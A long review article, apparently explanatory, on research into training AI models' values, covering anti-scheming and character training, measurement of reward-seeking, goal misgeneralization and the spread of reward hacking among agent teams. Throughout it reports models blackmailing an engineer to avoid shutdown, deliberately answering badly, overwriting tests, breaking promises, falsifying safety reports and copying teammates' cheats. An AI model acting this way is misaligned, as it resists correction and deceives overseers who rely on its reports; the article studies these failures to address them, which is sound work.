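Later training to improve the model's capabilities brought back a little of the bad behaviour. In a test of whether o4-mini would deliberately answer questions badly, it did so in none of 600 attempts after the anti-scheming training, but in 14 of 600 after further capability training. It didn't mention the anti-scheming rules in any of the 14. In many of them, it tried to work out how it was being graded and wrongly concluded that its developers wanted a low score. The researchers left this analysis out of their final paper because they hadn't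 had time to check it thoroughly. If the analysis is right, the model was trying to please a grader it had misunderstood, which the rules don't directly address.

### Reasons against demonstrations

Anthropic has more directly compared teaching reasons with teaching behaviour. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of this behaviour and tried to fix it.

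They concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat where the model had no tools and took no actions. When the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in dramatic stories. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the persona account, since the safety training seems to have shaped the Claude character more than the model's general idea of an AI.

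The researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave in scenarios like those in the tests, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new examples with extra instructions to think carefully about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets, but in the new one it more often explained its values instead of just ignoring the temptation.

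In their most efficient training data, called "difficult advice", a user faces the dilemma instead and the model gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. The model explains the risks, suggests ways to speed up approval and leaves the decision to the people responsible.

| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
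|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last column shows the average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, even though it contained only conversations, while the tests required the model to act.

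These results strongly suggest that reasons help, but they don't isolate that effect. When the advice data was prepared, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a long document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. This step was important, as the misalignment rate was 19% without it. The rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the explanation for it.

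Training on the advice data also improved results on a broader automated assessment, which covered situations unlike the blackmail tests. Training directly on scenarios similar to those tests had lowered the blackmail rate but did not bring the same wider benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Training on a test can therefore make the test less useful for finding problems without fixing them.

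Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence about its wider behaviour. The later models had not, so their scores are more informative. But other kinds of failure remain. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents.

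### Learning principles from documents

A model can also learn principles from documents that describe them. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on invented articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AI characters who behaved well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. After general chat training, this model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model that had the same chat training but hadn't been trained on the documents.

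The stories showed characters setting boundaries, handling criticism and staying calm, with narration that explained their thinking. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on good mental health mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked.

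Documents that explain the reasons for behaviour may help because examples alone are often consistent with several reasons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One set attributed the preferences to a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other to a fondness for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

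They then tried the method on a more serious problem, using an email agent that discovers its company may replace it and has a chance to cause harm to prevent this. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The models then learned from simple conversations that followed the same principles:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
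|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row copies the imitation stage of deliberative alignment but leaves out its reinforcement learning, so it isn't a test of OpenAI's full method. When Li and colleagues used more conversations, up to 80,000, Qwen3 eventually did about as well without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning. Reading about principles may therefore be a much faster way to learn them rather than the only way.

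Li and colleagues also compared explanations with more detailed rules. They started with five rules and added either the reasons for them or many specific sub-rules of about the same total length. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour. The biggest difference was in how often models twisted their rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This partly answers thezvi's worry about rulebooks, because models given the reasons for their rules seem less likely to look for ways round them.

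### Training a whole character

Companies also use written descriptions to shape a model's broader personality, a process they call character training. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published their full methods. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a public version and tested it on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease", for each character they wanted a model to adopt. A larger model answered prompts in that character, and a smaller model learned to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained on them. The researchers meant this last step to fill in details the original statements left out.

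The researchers had each model choose one of two traits to adopt, then had another model guess the choice from its answer. After training, the models more often chose traits that fitted their character and less often chose opposing ones. For the same character, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits also became more alike, and their average correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The trained characters were harder to break with hostile prompts than characters created by instructions alone, and the models' general abilities hardly changed.

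None of this training used reinforcement learning with newly generated attempts and rewards, so a model can acquire a fairly stable character without it. The method isn't inherently safe, because it also worked for one of the eleven characters that was a saboteur, hiding malice in helpful-sounding advice. Small differences in wording also mattered. A character devoted to human flourishing became less prone to flattery than one devoted to love for all living beings, although both became less arrogant.

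### What reinforcement learning adds

In Anthropic's experiments, the starting model mattered more than the reinforcement learning that followed. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, then gave all four the same reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make them less harmful. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout, and reinforcement learning improved them further. In a separate run of Anthropic's usual alignment training on a small model, misaligned behaviour fell only slightly and soon stopped falling.

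Kutasov and colleagues say they have also seen similar effects from reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and suitable rewards. They mostly used supervised fine-tuning because it made experiments faster. They also found that reinforcement learning worked better with more varied tasks. When they added descriptions of tools and more complex instructions to ordinary chat tasks, the model improved faster on the tests of blackmail and sabotage, even though it never needed the tools. Some of the apparent weakness of reinforcement learning may therefore come from the narrow tasks developers have used.

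Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found in *Beyond SFT* that reward can be more dependable than imitation. They used the same safety dataset to train small open reasoning models with each method. Imitation raised one model's safety score by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but another's by only 0.02. The examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and probably suited the first model better because it had already been trained on R1's reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved safety more consistently and did less damage to mathematical and scientific reasoning. The safety tests mainly measured whether models went along with harmful requests, which is a narrower goal than good character.

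Neither method necessarily removes all of a model's original unsafe behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, taught small open models to imitate the safety reasoning of other, mostly larger models. When they sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. The model's internal state after an unsafe answer was also closer to that of the original model. Choosing the answer whose internal state was least like the original model's reduced successful attacks by 28–35% on average across three benchmarks. The same method still reduced them by 22–48% after reinforcement learning, so some of the original behaviour had survived both stages of training.

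How much each method contributes therefore varies. Reinforcement learning produced much of the improvement in Constitutional AI, whereas in Anthropic's later experiments, models that were already better aligned after training on documents and examples remained so after reinforcement learning. Documents and explained examples seem to have more influence on how widely a model applies a principle, while reward seems better at making it follow the principle consistently. Developers can use both, and Anthropic reports that the benefits of documents, explained examples and varied reinforcement learning add up.

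### When the reward favours hacking

In all of these experiments, the reward was meant to favour good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't claim their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking from tasks that encourage it.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic provides some preliminary evidence. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about a fictional Claude, one in which it often hacked its rewards and one in which it never did. The documents discussed hacking but gave no examples of it. Training the largest model they tested on the first set raised its rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training it on the second set instead lowered the rate to 3.5%.

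Some of the documents against hacking claimed that doing what the user wants is the best way to maximise reward. As a side effect, the largest model reasoned about reward more often, in 2.2% of answers instead of 0.5%. A model that avoids hacking for this reason might start hacking again if it noticed that hacking earned more reward. The reasons developers give can therefore matter as much as the behaviour they recommend.

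More realistic later training removed the worst effects of the documents that described Claude as a hacker, including attempts to overwrite tests. Some milder effects survived, more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which already reflect what it has read.

They also put models through supervised training, which left very little sign of reward-seeking. They then used a simple form of reinforcement learning that encouraged hacking, and all the models hacked more. Those that had originally read about a reward-hacking Claude became much more likely to seek reward than the others, even though the supervised training had seemed to remove that tendency.

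## Does the model learn the good behaviour, or learn to please its grader?

An honest model and a reward-seeking one behave the same while the grader rewards what the developers want, so good behaviour alone can't show which one training has produced. To tell them apart, researchers have to find cases where honesty and reward conflict, or change what the model believes about its grader. When researchers changed these beliefs in a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, whether it kept a promise depended heavily on whether it thought the grader valued honesty. That version had no safety training, though, and researchers still disagree about how often reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking models.

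### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describes the agent that learned to run right instead of seeking a coin. It played CoinRun, a video game where a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. When the researchers moved the coin from the right-hand end of the level to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

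An agent trained to seek a coin learned to run right instead, which was probably easier to learn. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to new levels of the game but the goal its trainers had in mind did not.

A success rate can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained this way got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%, because it often ran into the coin by accident.

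An agent can also come to value something that was only a means to reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned no reward.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the coin agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level. Agents trained that way still went to the coin wherever it was.

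Language models can learn the wrong lesson in a similar way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A, and the models learned to choose by position. The training also changed their answers on data unlike their training data, and further training without the bias reversed this only unevenly.

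Developers could fix that fault by shuffling the answers, just as they can move the coin. They can't do the same with a grader's approval, because that approval is the reward in every training task. No training task can therefore reward a model for doing the right thing when the grader disapproves.

### Why good behaviour doesn't reveal the motive

Two models might both report that their code fails a test, one because the user would want to know and the other because it expects a reward. Both get the same score, and training strengthens each model's existing motive.

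Training can still favour one motive if the model already leans towards it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model that is a mixture of fixed dispositions, each responsible for a share of its answers. The share depends on an internal score, which training changes at the rate

share × (reward for this disposition − average reward)

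Suppose that honest and grader-pleasing dispositions both earn a reward of 1, and a careless one earns nothing:

| | Honest | Grader-pleasing | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share at the start | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Share when carelessness has fallen to 1% | 95% | 4% | 1% |

At the start, the average reward is 0.4, so the honest disposition's score rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the grader-pleasing one's at 0.06. The honest disposition comes to dominate because it was more common at the start. If the starting shares had been swapped, the grader-pleasing disposition would have ended at 95%. Real models don't consist of a few fixed dispositions, but the calculation offers one reason why models that Anthropic had aligned better before reinforcement learning stayed better aligned throughout it.

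Barzdukas and colleagues also built a small language model with two planted dispositions, Alice and Bob. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused the same questions when they were labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to the A questions only. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero. It fell because training had favoured Alice, which refused B questions, and not because the model had lost the ability to answer them. Because the researchers planted this flaw, the experiment shows only that such a failure is possible.

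Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report a less artificial case in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to follow a short constitution, which included a rule never to game an evaluation. Part of the training rewarded the model when a judge found that its answers followed the constitution. Afterwards, the model exploited flawed grading less often than the original model in short written tasks, but it cheated about as often in large software projects with impossible tests.

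The researchers then trained it on coding tasks where hacking earned reward, with questions about the constitution making up about a quarter of each training step. These questions didn't reduce hacking on the impossible coding tasks. The model could earn reward from the judge in conversation and from the tests by cheating, without giving up either. Khursheed and colleagues think rewarding the rule during longer agentic tasks, or in larger amounts, might work better.

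### Goals left over from earlier training

A new stage of training doesn't necessarily replace what a model learned to pursue in an earlier one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on a different object. To find out what the agents had learned to pursue, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first, using 276 different pairs.

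The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even for objects they had never trained on. Giving each object a single score was enough to correctly predict about 90% of the choices held out for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features rewarded in the first stage kept some of their value after the second, even if the second goal didn't have them. If the two goals shared a feature, its value increased and the agent learned to value the new feature less.

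Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model, in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training adds to the features of the current goal until that goal reaches a target value. In the full version, some features gain value faster than others, but the idea is easier to see if they all gain it equally. With a target of 4, the values are:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
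|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When the second stage begins, the agent already values a black cross at 2 because of its shape, so training adds only 1 to the value of each of its features. The agent ends up valuing red more than black, even though its most recent training rewarded only black objects.

The researchers fitted the full version to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to matter less than which goals the agent trained on.

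If language models learn in a similar way, a model that has already learned to look for what its grader checks might earn its reward for honesty mostly through that habit, and so learn less about honesty itself. This is speculation, since the agents were small image-based networks that learned to walk through mazes.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking directly in July 2026. They define it as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so they changed those beliefs and checked whether its behaviour changed.

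The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that presented the grader's preferences as fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how models responded, so the models had no behaviour to copy. If the researchers had described the preferences in the prompt instead, a capable model might not have believed the description, or might have recognised it as a test.

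Changing one of a model's beliefs wasn't enough to show whom it was trying to please. If a model starts using a certain style of code after learning that its grader likes it, the model might have inferred that users like it too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

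The final method therefore sets the grader against someone else, such as the developer. The researchers train two copies of the same model on documents with opposite claims, then calculate

gap = rate of A when the grader wants A and the developer wants B − rate of A when the grader wants B and the developer wants A

Suppose A is building a Python list with a list comprehension (a compact expression) and B is using an ordinary loop. If the first copy uses A in 80% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero.

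For a test of honesty, A was breaking a promise. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but to get access it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint (a saved copy of a model from partway through training) of o3:

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task done and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when it believed the reverse | Gap |
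|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken promises about as often before it read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to do this. Its behaviour changed when it came to believe that the grader valued honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Its honesty therefore depended on its beliefs about the grader too.

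In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that keeping the promise would make the tests fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. In a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify safety reports, the late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one.

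The researchers measured the same kind of gap for three neutral choices of coding style, at four points in o3's training. Gaps between the grader and another party grew during training. Gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to whatever it read. The growth in the grader gaps was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

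### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it worked for two versions, but the one trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly.

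The researchers think this version had learned its aim less well, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. They may be right, but the error made a model look more reward-seeking than its trainers had intended. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap in a single version. By that standard, the method did work for the third version, because training had moved it towards users.

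The method also gave sensible results for models that other people had trained. Redwood Research supplied versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to hack coding tests through reinforcement learning. In GPT-OSS, the average gap in the grader's favour on the list-building choice rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the hacking version. In Kimi, it rose from 2 to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that the training had affected GPT-OSS more deeply than Kimi. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the models had probably become more responsive to graders in general.

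Chance differences between fine-tuning runs probably don't explain results this large. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with different samples of documents, the final rates differed by only about 4 points. But the samples overlapped a lot, so fresh documents each time might have produced more variation.

The main limitation is the choice of model. The o3 checkpoints came from a single training run to improve capabilities, before any safety training, and o3 is now well behind OpenAI's best models. The results therefore don't show whether a model rewarded for honesty, like the one Jagadeesh and colleagues trained, would stop being honest if it believed the grader rewarded something else.

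The method also fine-tunes models on beliefs that the researchers knew to be false, which could change the models in other ways. More capable models might notice that the beliefs were implanted. Negative results are also hard to interpret, because models sometimes fail to recall what they have read when working on a complicated task. When vigji found no effect in Olmo 3, for example, the model may not have been a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have influenced it enough.

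### Reasoning about the grader

Models' written reasoning is another source of evidence. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored when the task doesn't mention this. They call it metagaming, after tabletop players who use knowledge from outside the game. For example, a model given an impossible coding task wrote about whether hidden tests would detect its workaround.

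Metagaming increased during the same capabilities training of o3. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on such tests. Metagaming in general also increased on difficult engineering tasks. On the task about falsifying reports, metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

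The effects of safety training varied widely between tests. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming on the falsification task fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. But in a test where the model could deliberately do badly to avoid being held back from release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

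Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell why the model improved so much on the falsification task. It may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may still reason about the grader but no longer write about it.

Models can respond to a grader without writing about it. In a separate set of tests by Højmark and colleagues, the o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also cites internal evidence from two newer models. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In at least some tasks, suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

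A model might work out what its grader wants and then do something else, so thinking about a grader isn't the same as seeking its approval. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. These figures include only metagaming that the models put into words.

### Does reward become the goal?

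Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that training by reward doesn't generally produce a system whose main goal is reward. On this view, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it. For example, a trainer might press a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably attending to the rubbish and the bin when the reward arrives, so it becomes more inclined to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no obvious reason to want to press it. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants without making that most people's main aim.

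The argument is weaker for language models, as Turner has since acknowledged. The robot starts with no information about reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward, graders and AI systems that cheat when its reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about what the grader will reward, and this helps it score well, training will strengthen that habit like any other. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a model that reliably chooses reward over completing its task.

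Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because working out what the grader wants is useful in almost every training task, whereas a habit such as writing tidy code helps only in some. Models are also getting better at recognising their situation, and companies are using more reinforcement learning. They worry that reward-seeking will make it harder to train good behaviour, since a reward-seeker could learn what graders want in one more situation without changing its aims. They cite early evidence from OpenAI and Apollo's anti-scheming study, where the benefits of training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

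High scores in training can't settle the dispute. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris make this point in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which compares motives by how well the behaviour they produce would do in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists three main groups of motives that could all do equally well:

- wanting to score well, or to have whatever else makes training preserve a motive
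- wanting something that the model could achieve later, if it keeps its influence after training
- having a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn just as much reward.

Turner's view is closest to the patchwork. Even models that want to score well could differ slightly in what they want. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* distinguishes a model that wants high reward for a whole task from one that wants training to reinforce each action. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that comparing motives in this way leaves out how a model's motives might change when it reflects on them.

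The two sides do make different predictions about some cases:

| Case | If reward mainly builds habits | If models come to seek approval | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's beliefs about its grader change | Its behaviour changes little | Its behaviour follows the new belief | A 78-point gap in late o3, but no effect in Olmo 3 |
| Capabilities training continues | Habits that suit the tasks get stronger | Beliefs about the grader matter more | The grader's influence grew during o3's training |
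| A model can change its own reward | It usually does the task | It usually takes the reward | An earlier Claude model changed its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials |
| Nobody is grading | Its habits continue | Its behaviour becomes hard to predict | No reliable test, because a model may suspect that any test has a grader |

The o3 results are good evidence that a model can care more about its grader than about its developers' wishes. They don't show that it values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about the grader, whatever its reason for wanting approval. Turner's claim is mainly about models that want the reward itself, and the small number of attempts to change the reward function supports it. Both sides could therefore be partly right. Models may learn to work out what a grader will reward as one habit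 among many, and use it mostly in tasks that resemble their training. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, so a model might follow the grader when it writes code but rely on other habits in ordinary conversation.

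## Does the trained behaviour hold up under pressure and in real use?

Rewarding good traits made OpenAI's model harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile instructions, but the evidence that it also resists harmful retraining is weaker. Ordinary work can also push agents to misbehave. In one large set of experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. The newest released models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely engage in reward hacking in one independent set of tests. But earlier models from both companies cheated on cybersecurity exercises, and some broke into outside systems while their developers were testing them.

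### Hostile instructions

Jagadeesh and colleagues define persistence as how well good behaviour survives attempts to steer a model away from it. In their first test, they began each conversation by telling the model to play a character. One was a bad medical adviser who misleads people, sounds certain when the evidence is weak and leaves out important considerations. Another gave the kind of mental-health answers that OpenAI forbids. A third was a careful medical adviser, included to check whether the model still responded to good instructions.

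They compared the trait-trained model with the compute-matched baseline. The scores are averages over five tests of health and mental-health advice:

| Character in the prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Harmful mental-health adviser | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical character lowered the baseline's score by 64% and the trait-trained model's by 26%. The harmful mental-health character hardly affected the trait-trained model. The helpful character raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions.

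Since the rest of their training matched, the trait conversations and their rewards together are the likely cause of the difference.

However, all five tests were about health, which the training had covered. The helpful character also called for behaviour that the training already rewarded, so it doesn't show how the model handles an unusual but legitimate role, such as a bad doctor in a film script. The prompts were fixed, whereas a determined attacker keeps trying new ones until one works. Jagadeesh and colleagues say researchers should test whether the trained behaviour persists under stronger attacks.

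### Retraining on bad advice

A harmful prompt disappears when the conversation ends, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because developers can't control what people train them to do. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the trait-trained model on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice, the kind of data that often causes emergent misalignment. They did the same to a version of the model from before reinforcement learning. Both got worse on every test:

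| Test | Drop without reinforcement learning | Drop in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad health advice almost as thoroughly as the other model, at least on HealthBench, so the fine-tuning clearly had an effect. But the damage spread much less to its other behaviour.

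The comparison doesn't show that the trait rewards caused this. The trait-trained model had been through a full run of reinforcement learning, 95% of which was OpenAI's standard training, while the other model had been through none of it. The results are equally consistent with standard training alone reducing the drop in general misalignment from 0.36 to 0.10, in which case the trait rewards would account for only the last 0.02, or reducing it only to 0.34, in which case they would account for 0.26.

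The researchers acknowledge that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might entrench good behaviour. There is some independent reason to take this seriously, since exploits in the four games with planted loopholes often lasted longer when models had learned them by reward than by imitation. To test the possibility, the researchers would need to fine-tune the compute-matched baseline on the same bad advice.

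In the simplified calculation given earlier for the persona account, three bad examples took a model from 99% confidence in an honest Assistant to a 91% probability of a malicious one. If the model had begun 99.99% confident, the probability of a malicious Assistant would be only 9% after three examples but 91% after five, so entrenching the honest Assistant more firmly might only delay the change. Jagadeesh and colleagues likewise want tests with longer fine-tuning, other models and other kinds of harmful data.

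Entrenchment would also carry risks. If reinforcement learning can make a good character hard to remove, it can presumably do the same for a bad one, and the researchers warn against locking in traits that developers later regret.

### Copying a teammate's shortcut

A model's behaviour can get worse even when nobody attacks it. Agents increasingly work in teams and build on each other's output, so one agent's cheating can become an example for the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

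Each agent received a coding problem from ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, usually with one visible test that expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade special cases for test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Code automatically received an "accepted" label if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

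Those figures may exaggerate the teammate's influence, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt the next. Later experiments avoided this by planting accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

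Luna cheated far more often in a team than alone, even when it had no cheat to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling team members that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. This description of the grader was enough to weaken an explicit rule. When single agents read the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents worked without it and the shared file was empty, only 4 of 68 did.

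Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file also cheated.

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it gives them working code for a test that no honest solution can pass. Both reasons probably contribute. Agents copied identical code more often when it was labelled "accepted", which supports the permission explanation, but they also copied rejected code, which permission can't easily explain.

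Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the copied code had no label, but 82% cheated if it was marked as accepted. Repeating the warning helped in a test with unlabelled code and one cheating teammate, where 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two.

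The effect lasted within a conversation but mostly disappeared outside it. When given a new problem with no cheat in the file, agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The models' weights hadn't changed, so this isn't evidence of lasting misalignment. Vaid leaves open whether training later models on records of accepted cheats would make the effect last.

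Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and left all submissions unlabelled. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

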